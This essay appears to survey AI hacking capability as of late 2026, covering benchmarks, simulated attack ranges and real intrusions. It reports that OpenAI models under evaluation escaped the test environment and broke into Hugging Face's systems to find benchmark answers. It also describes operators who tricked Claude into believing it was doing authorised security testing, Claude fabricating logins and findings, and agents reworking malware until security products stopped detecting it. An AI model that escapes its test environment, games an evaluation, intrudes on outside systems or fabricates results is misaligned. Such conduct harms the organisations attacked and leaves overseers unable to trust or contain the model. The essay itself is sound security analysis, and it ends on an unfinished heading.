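The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice tasks require less than a year, and expert tasks typically require more than ten. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. By 2025, the figure was 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task.

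Such scores depend partly on the scaffold. When the institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model, the success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. Models from 2023 might therefore have done somewhat better with 2025 tools.

Hacking contests let researchers compare AI models directly with people. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests whose puzzles were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers. They pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT or gave it to OpenAI's coding agent, and showed the model the error message if its solution failed. In the most prestigious contest, GPT-5 came 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle. It finished just behind the team ranked third in the world and just ahead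 of the team ranked seventh.

That comparison probably overstates GPT-5's skill. The contest was a qualifying round, so strong teams may have done only enough to qualify. GPT-5 solved one cryptography puzzle in 35 minutes, while the median successful team took nearly six hours. But Reworr and colleagues counted the teams' time from when the puzzle appeared, including any hours they spent asleep or on other puzzles. The fastest team took 25 minutes. Still, only about 8% of teams solved that puzzle, and GPT-5 did it with almost no help.

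By the spring of 2026, models were solving most of AISI's expert tasks. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four figures are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If AISI ran the test that way, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by three attempts out of 105, which is no real difference, but beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 20. In one task, GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes to work out how a program functioned without its source code, which Digital Today reports might take an expert 12 hours.

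### What 100% on ExploitBench means

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it. It earns partial credit for intermediate results and full credit if it can run code of its choice. Earlier in 2026, Mythos Preview earned full credit on 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

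A perfect score does not mean that Astra never failed. The model has five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success is enough for full credit. Suppose a model succeeded on 60% of its attempts, independently of one another. Its chance of at least one success in five would be

$$1-0.4^5\approx0.99$$

and its chance of managing that on all 41 flaws would be $0.99^{41}$, or about two in three. Astra is probably more reliable than this, since it also got full marks with little reasoning. Counting the best of five attempts is reasonable for this skill, because attackers can also retry offline.

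Memorization is a more serious problem, because the flaws are public and OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of them in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead recalled and used a different published flaw in the same software. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39% on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, an analysis of the launch figures.

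The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. Even on these flaws, Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its 19 underlying programs were written privately, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

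The 39% result is the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw, since the 100% mainly shows that the original test has become too easy. OpenAI has already retired its own capture-the-flag tests for the same reason.

### Real systems with no planted flaw

The security company Irregular, which tests AI models for their ability to attack computer systems, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra before release. Its FrontierCyber benchmark puts the model in a position closer to an attacker's. It consists of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Each has a goal that can be verified, but nobody has planted a flaw or laid out a route. Success may require a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the people who maintain the software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor on this benchmark and two others:

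| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Single skill: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skill: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skill: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
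| Attack scenarios with several stages | 27% | 59% |

Irregular grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and both models did better on Hard than on Medium. Even professional test writers could not reliably predict which challenges would be difficult for a model, as one would expect if its capabilities are uneven.

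Astra found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone, among other targets. The browser test had one layer of protection switched off, so that flaw alone would not take over an ordinary browser. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the makers. It estimates that, across all its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

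Most of the Medium and Hard challenges and all seven Elite challenges remained unsolved. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning a system with all its protections in place.

OpenAI's own specialists had more success. They asked Astra to break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. The model had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents working on parts of the problem). It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

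These results may reflect different amounts of help and computing power, since Irregular's tests ran without internet access. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's results show that Astra could break into at least some well-protected software, but it could not do so consistently in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's results contributed to the company's decision to rate Astra's cyber capability "Critical".

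### AISLE's argument about small models

OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, but anyone can download a small open model and run it without restrictions. A public argument about how much such models can do began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Anthropic published several of the flaws as examples. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, responded within days in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

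Fort argues that finding software flaws involves several tasks that need different amounts of intelligence: deciding which code to examine, recognising what is wrong with it, discarding false alarms and writing a fix. If a cheap model can recognise flaws, a company can run it over all the code and build the rest of the system around it. The advantage would then come from the system rather than from access to the strongest model.

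To test the recognition step, AISLE showed eight inexpensive models only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) containing a publicised flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One model explained it fully and another partly, while Qwen3 32B, which had correctly judged the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

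The score of eight out of eight on the FreeBSD flaw does not show that the models can tell vulnerable code from safe code, because a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored the same. A reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the flaw after FreeBSD had fixed it. AISLE then gave seven of the models the corrected code, and they raised false alarms in 13 of 19 attempts. Fort accepts that a tool with this many false alarms would overwhelm the software's maintainers, and argues that the surrounding system has to filter them out.

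False alarms matter much more when the model searches a whole program, where nearly all the code is sound. If a share $\pi$ of functions contain a flaw, and the model flags a share $s$ of the flawed ones and a share $f$ of the sound ones, the proportion of its warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one function in 1,000 is flawed, a model that catches every flaw but wrongly flags 5% of sound functions will raise about 50 false alarms for each real flaw, so only 2% of its warnings will be correct. AISLE's original test measured only $s$, using code that the researchers already knew was flawed.

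### Finding a flaw without being shown it

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared how well models identify a flaw when given a whole file and when given only the flawed function. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each had eight attempts to find each flaw in the whole file. For the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading commercial models named the right function as their main finding in only 2 of 24 attempts. When shown that function alone, they identified the nature of the flaw in all 24. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the five models' 40 whole-file attempts named the right function first and explained part of the problem.

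Searching a whole file is still a far smaller task than searching an operating system, and the models had been told there was something to find. But a better procedure can recover much of the lost performance. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts this way, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Of five publicised cases, three were fully reproduced by at least one of the two models, and neither model got more than partway on the other two. Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full FreeBSD exploit.

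AISLE then searched a whole system. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that ran OpenAI's cheapest model over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. The scanner produced hundreds of warnings, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with stronger coding assistants. Several were real flaws, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. All this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees. Small models can therefore help find new flaws in a large system, at least when stronger assistants review their warnings. Fort acknowledges that this approach would probably miss many of the harder flaws AISLE has found by other means, and he does not report that it found the publicised OpenBSD flaw.

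An independent user tried the scanner with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reports that neither model's first run put the known flaw on its final list, although both models usually caught it in repeated runs on the file that contained it. False alarms were the bigger problem. In one run, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the known flaw. Adding a step to check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the list to five with the same model.

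All three companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* Fort claims that AISLE's product matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Semgrep recommends first narrowing the search with conventional software, which suits its business of selling code scanners. Vidoc describes checking and prioritising findings as the real difficulty, and it sells a system for doing that.

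Results on widely used software support both sides. Fort points out that AISLE found six confirmed flaws in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, after Mythos had found one and the maintainers had fixed it. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that the Firefox browser's developers fixed in April 2026. The curl result is good evidence for AISLE's commercial system, which is different from the small models in Fort's first experiment.

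Fort is right that small models have some of the necessary skill and that the surrounding system makes a large difference. But the experiments don't show that a small model could replace Mythos in an attack. AISLE did not ask its models to build working exploits. Also, defenders can review a few dozen doubtful findings, while an agent working alone has to decide for itself which are real.

### What a high score predicts

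A good result on one hacking skill doesn't reliably predict results on another. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were level on AISI's expert tasks, but Mythos Preview gained full control on at least eight times as many ExploitBench flaws. Yet Mythos came 15th of 17 models when Semgrep measured how many known cases of one common type of website flaw each could find. Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the other models, according to *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, so the exact rank means little.

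Low scores reveal more about whole attacks than high scores do. A model that can't exploit a flaw after someone has explained it will not get through an attack that depends on exploiting one. A high score means that a lack of this skill is unlikely to stop the attack. A human attacker can also use high scores to decide which part of the work to give the model.

Success at the whole attack also depends on skills the test left out. GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of AISI's expert tasks at least once in five attempts, but Digital Today reports that it completed the 32-step simulated network attack in only two of ten attempts. Irregular's results for Astra suggest that difficulty evading detection could hold back a stronger model. Astra solved 20 of the 22 single-skill tasks at least once. Its success rate was 100% at attacking networks and at exploiting flaws, so the two tasks it never solved must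 have involved evading detection. An intruder in a real network could rarely overcome that weakness by retrying.

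## Complete attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks and defence. Before April 2026, no model had finished either of the institute's two simulated attacks on whole company networks. By December, two models had taken control of the research systems in a much better-protected network in every run that finished. These results are strong evidence that AI can now keep a long attack going without human help, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if somebody were defending the network.

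### What a range adds to a puzzle

A range differs from a hacking puzzle in that the goal lies several machines beyond the first one the model breaks into. The model has to find out what else is on the network, choose where to go next, and work out what its new access lets it do there. Some machines lead nowhere, and others become useful only hours after the model has given up on them, when it finds information on another machine that lets it in. A model that has lost that information is stuck, even if it could have solved either half as a separate puzzle.

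Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is a private set of tests built around this difference. It has three levels. A task tests one skill, a path tests a sequence of steps along one route, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes and incomplete information. To build a scenario, Irregular studies a real incident to work out which decisions the attackers faced and which steps depended on others. It then builds a new network around the same structure, so a model can't succeed by remembering a published solution. The scenarios can include monitoring tools that react to the intruder, and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived.

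According to Irregular, models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors. Typical failures include following a dead end for too long and acting on outdated information about the network. Single-skill tests can miss large differences between models. In Irregular's results for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra performed nearly equally on isolated network attacks, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often on attack scenarios with several stages.

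An academic review of 111 studies of AI agents that try to break into systems found the same weakness. The agents lost track of login details, open connections and routes through the network as they moved from one stage to the next (reported in Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). Studies take months to run and publish, so most of these agents probably used models weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

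### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack runs from reconnaissance to full control of a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route for it to find.

The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead therefore came from the three complete attacks. A few hard stages in the middle of the attack could produce this pattern, since a model that got past them would have a good chance of finishing, but ten attempts are too few to be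 sure.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

(An earlier press report credited GPT-5.5 with two completed attacks rather than three.)

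The improvement from three to six could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still score at least three higher up to about 13% of the time. A small change in skill could also produce the improvement. If the steps were independent, the success rate on each would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%.

Cooling Tower gives better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had completed it before. The range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. As AISI points out, this happened without a new model release, so a model's name doesn't fully indicate what it can do.

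In October, the consulting company Booz Allen got stronger results in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. A laboratory differs from a working plant, and Booz Allen sells security services, but the test suggests that unfamiliar industrial equipment is little obstacle in itself.

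### What a larger token budget buys

On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models got further as the token budget grew towards its limit of 100 million, and that recent models gained the most. Extra tokens help only if a model has something new to try, so this is indirect evidence that recent models are better at abandoning dead ends. The comparison with older models is rough because AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 million tokens, and gave four of the models released between those two and the most recent ones only five attempts each at the full budget.

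An attacker could also use tokens to start again after a failure. At the first version's success rate of 30%, three independent attempts would have a 66% chance of producing at least one complete attack. A complete attack would take 3.3 attempts on average, or up to 333 million tokens. At the newer version's 60%, the average would be up to 167 million tokens. These figures apply only if a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the tokens used. That is the case in an undefended range, but in a real network the first failure may alert somebody and make the second attempt harder.

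### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work and software that protects individual machines.

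AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path that the network's designers had not planted. Success is more impressive than it would be with a planted path, which the designers know can be exploited, but failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no path to find.

The goal was administrator-level control of the Windows systems in the research section. The models received that goal and no guidance on how to reach it. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

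| Model | Attacks completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

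Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had needed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how fast human attackers would have been. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much.

GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra because it finished sooner. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successful attacks would have fitted within the budget that AISI set for the easier ranges in the spring.

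AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. But the other two models found a route, so the lack of one does not explain Sol's failures. Irregular's isolated network tasks would have given little indication of such a large difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while the multi-stage scenarios gave more.

### Persistence and recovery

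In February 2026, agents attempting long attacks still needed people to get them past simple errors. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra typically worked for almost two days without human intervention, and it had no known method to follow. AISI, quoted by Zorz, says the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

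To work in this way, an agent must be able to remember and recover from failures. The models combined information they had gathered on different systems, which the agents in the review of 111 studies struggled to do. To repair a tool, a model has to detect that it is broken. Many ideas in experimental work turn out to be wrong, so the successful runs almost certainly included failures that the model got past by trying something else.

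This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's performance in Epoch AI's office test, where it mistook the effects of its own faulty set-up for a discovery. The likely explanation is that a network gives clearer feedback than a research project. If an idea about a computer system is wrong, the attack based on it usually fails, and the model can see the failure. Nothing in the office test indicated to the model that its finding was false. Zero Energy therefore shows that the models can recover from mistakes that become visible, but it gives little reason to think that they have become good at noticing mistakes that cause no obvious failure.

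The range also made it unusually easy to recover from mistakes, because nobody locked an account or disconnected a machine in response to a wrong guess. The models could make as many mistakes as their time and token budget allowed.

### No one to notice

The test's most important limit is that Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to read the warnings and respond. The models had to cope only with automated protection on its machines. Thesis9 notes that the result therefore does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network. Evading detection was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's single-skill tests.

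The time an attack takes matters much more when somebody is looking. Suppose the defenders have the same chance $d$ of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour. The chance that an attack lasting $t$ hours escapes them is

$$(1-d)^t$$

If $d$ were 5%, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would escape detection 11% of the time, compared with 45% for one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 76% for one as long as that model's fastest run. The 5% is only an illustration. A well-staffed company might do much better and a small one much worse, and an agent that experiments on live systems may be easier to spot than one that uses a stolen password. But the calculation shows why a faster model is more dangerous even if it is no better at hiding, and why 12 successes out of 12 in an unwatched network could become a much lower rate in a watched one.

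In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. The Zero Energy range has automated protection but no real-time response. Until AISI adds it, its ranges can't measure how well a model chooses between a quick action that might raise an alarm and a slow one that probably won't.

### The other limits of the test

A network error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they could directly reach internal systems that should have been accessible only by breaking through other machines. AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models could take control of Zero Energy once inside, but poor evidence that they could have got in from outside. The comparison with The Last Ones is still fair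 on this point, because that range deliberately gives the model network access. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login information, because they did not work well inside the simulation. This could matter a lot, since the goal was to gain administrator access. Only a test with the protections on would show whether the models could have found another way. The missing software updates matter less. The systems lacked updates from September onwards, so they were more than two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A careful organisation would have installed at least some of those updates, but many organisations are slower.

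The goal was narrow. Control of the research systems would give a thief access to much of what a research company wants to protect, so the remaining technical work might be small. But the thief would still have to decide which files were valuable and get them out, and an attacker who wanted to disrupt the company would have different work to do. The test left out this work because it ended at a point that AISI could check. The model always had a clear definition of success, as it would in a hacking puzzle.

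It is harder to say whether the network's size helped or hindered the models. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Zorz reports that AISI considers a network without cloud services unusual today. A model had less to search and fewer irrelevant machines to waste time on, but it also had fewer weaknesses to find, because intruders often get in through old systems and careless users. The test doesn't show whether an ordinary company would be easier to attack than Zero Energy or only more confusing.

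AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. The results are still evidence of what the models can do, but an ordinary customer could not expect the same results from the public version. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the released model has tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who want broader access.

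The lack of internet access held the models back, and AISI thinks they might do better with a stronger scaffold, a larger budget or some human guidance. AISI also did not test how useful they would be to a human attacker. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable as a description of the models' skill. But the findings do not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because defenders and the protections missing from the test could lower that rate.

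### What counts as a hardened target

AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to this second criterion.

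The models received only a high-level goal, and AISI judged their methods to be original. It is less clear that the target was hardened. Experts had designed the network to resist attack, but it lacked some standard protections, and the models began inside its outer defences. It would not count as "fully hardened" as Irregular used the term in September, so the result does not contradict Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra broke into no such target.

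OpenAI's definition of "Critical" also doesn't mention defenders who respond, so a model could meet it and still fail against an alert security team. A "Critical" rating therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably attack a defended organisation. The rating can still be right, since a company has good reason to act before a model can beat every defence.

### One network attacked 23 times

The two Astra models together completed all 23 of their attacks. That is too few runs to establish perfect reliability, even on this one network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete 12 out of 12 runs about one time in 20.

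Generalising to other networks is much harder. On METR's software tasks, one model's repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail, because the outcome depends heavily on the task. If the same is true of networks, 23 attacks on Zero Energy are closer to one observation than to 23. Suppose the models could take over only half of all networks with this level of protection, but succeeded every time on that half. The one network AISI built would have an even chance of being in that half, and if it was, AISI would have seen the same results.

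The earlier results make it unlikely that Zero Energy just happened to suit the models. GPT-6 Astra also improved greatly on Irregular's scenarios, which use several different networks, but it still failed about four in ten attempts. Some of those scenarios may be harder, or may include the monitoring and human behaviour that Zero Energy lacks. To estimate how many well-protected networks a model could take over, AISI would need more ranges with different designs. Each may take months to build, but the models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

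## Real intrusions, and how much people still did

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is the clearest known case of AI carrying out a long intrusion against a real organisation without human direction. In the other well-documented cases, people chose the targets and AI did most of the technical work. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security products, and some of it is weak.

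### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group succeeded against about one target in six, but nobody knows how it would have done without AI.

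Claude and its operators divided the work as follows:

| Stage | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose the targets and persuaded the model that it was doing authorised security testing |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to a live attack |
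| Moving through the network | Tried stolen logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person needed five to twenty minutes. People supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples.

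Those percentages leave out the work people did to build the scaffold before the attacks began. The group had written software that split each attack into small tasks, handed them to separate copies of Claude, tracked progress and decided when to move to the next stage. Agents of that period were poor at this sort of planning and record-keeping.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude could easily have checked whether the logins worked, but recognising that a document is already public takes more judgment.

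Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Other critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic corrected one figure in its announcement, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

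Tentler's objection has weakened since then, because models have completed much longer attacks in tests. The complaint about missing evidence is still valid. Anthropic could see everything the group asked Claude to do, but it inferred the 80–90% figure from patterns of activity, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also couldn't see any work the group did without Claude.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

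The attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and the models left the test environment. They looked for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI said the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and had no malicious intent.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent got in through the system that processes datasets, gained greater control of the machine it was on, collected login details and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked computers) over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets.

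skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces part of the company's later reconstruction. A combination of OpenAI models spent about two and a half days inside the network. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds over the whole attack, although the agent did most of its work on a single day.

Most of those actions failed, but most failures barely set the agent back, and it could quickly try something else. Hugging Face similarly pointed to "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". The agent also took some care. At least once it used a setting that simulates an action without carrying it out, and Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

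The case addresses one of the doubts about simulated networks, because Hugging Face was a working company with real users and a security team. The agent also chose its own target, whereas people chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign. Its choice was easier than choosing targets for espionage, because the agent had a precise aim and Hugging Face is an obvious place to look for datasets.

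The Hugging Face intrusion is weaker evidence about stealth. Defenders did notice the attack, but only after days of activity. Hugging Face used language models to sort through its security alerts, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent's last action came after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

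If intruders faced a 5% risk of being stopped each hour, as in the Zero Energy illustration, fewer than one in 20 would last 60 hours. The agent lasted about that long, so either it was lucky or the real risk was well below 5%. We can't tell which from one case. We also can't tell how often such an attack would succeed, because failed attempts on other companies might have gone unreported.

The evidence is still better than for any other case here, because the victim had a detailed log of the attacker's actions and the developer confirmed that the models were its own.

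### Espionage and extortion in 2026

The best-documented later operation by a state is a Russian espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic links the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a group that other researchers had already connected to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones.

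AI contributed at every stage. It researched targets, ran phishing operations (which trick people into giving up access), issued commands on victims' machines and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group copied emails from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. People set the targets and directed movement through some networks, but otherwise stepped in mainly to revise the instructions that controlled the automated work.

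The group also automated part of avoiding detection. AI agents monitored whether security products recognised the group's malicious software and, when one did, modified and retested the software until none detected it. This made one aspect of stealth a verifiable task, because a security product returns a quick result and the attacker can repeat the test in private. It did not solve the harder problem of behaving inconspicuously inside a network while people are watching, since a program's actions can reveal it even if no product recognises it.

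The same report describes criminals Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens, which keep users signed in, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another attack, the criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

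People still decided whom to attack and what to do with the stolen data, including whom to threaten. They also made mistakes, such as when one operator exposed the address of a server used in the attacks. The criminals' boasts are weaker evidence than Anthropic's records of what its models did. For example, the criminals said they could remotely control the charging of customers' electric cars, but Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

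Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The ShinyHunters cases support this better than the Russian one, because a state espionage group had skilled people before it had AI. CyberScoop highlights another supporting case from the report, in which Chinese undergraduates ran what amounted to an exploit workshop. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had seen, so they can't show what a typical criminal achieves with AI.

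The attackers in the report used Anthropic's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none of the cyber operations used its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The report therefore records what people did with the models they could get, and it lags behind what the strongest models could do in tests at the end of 2026.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

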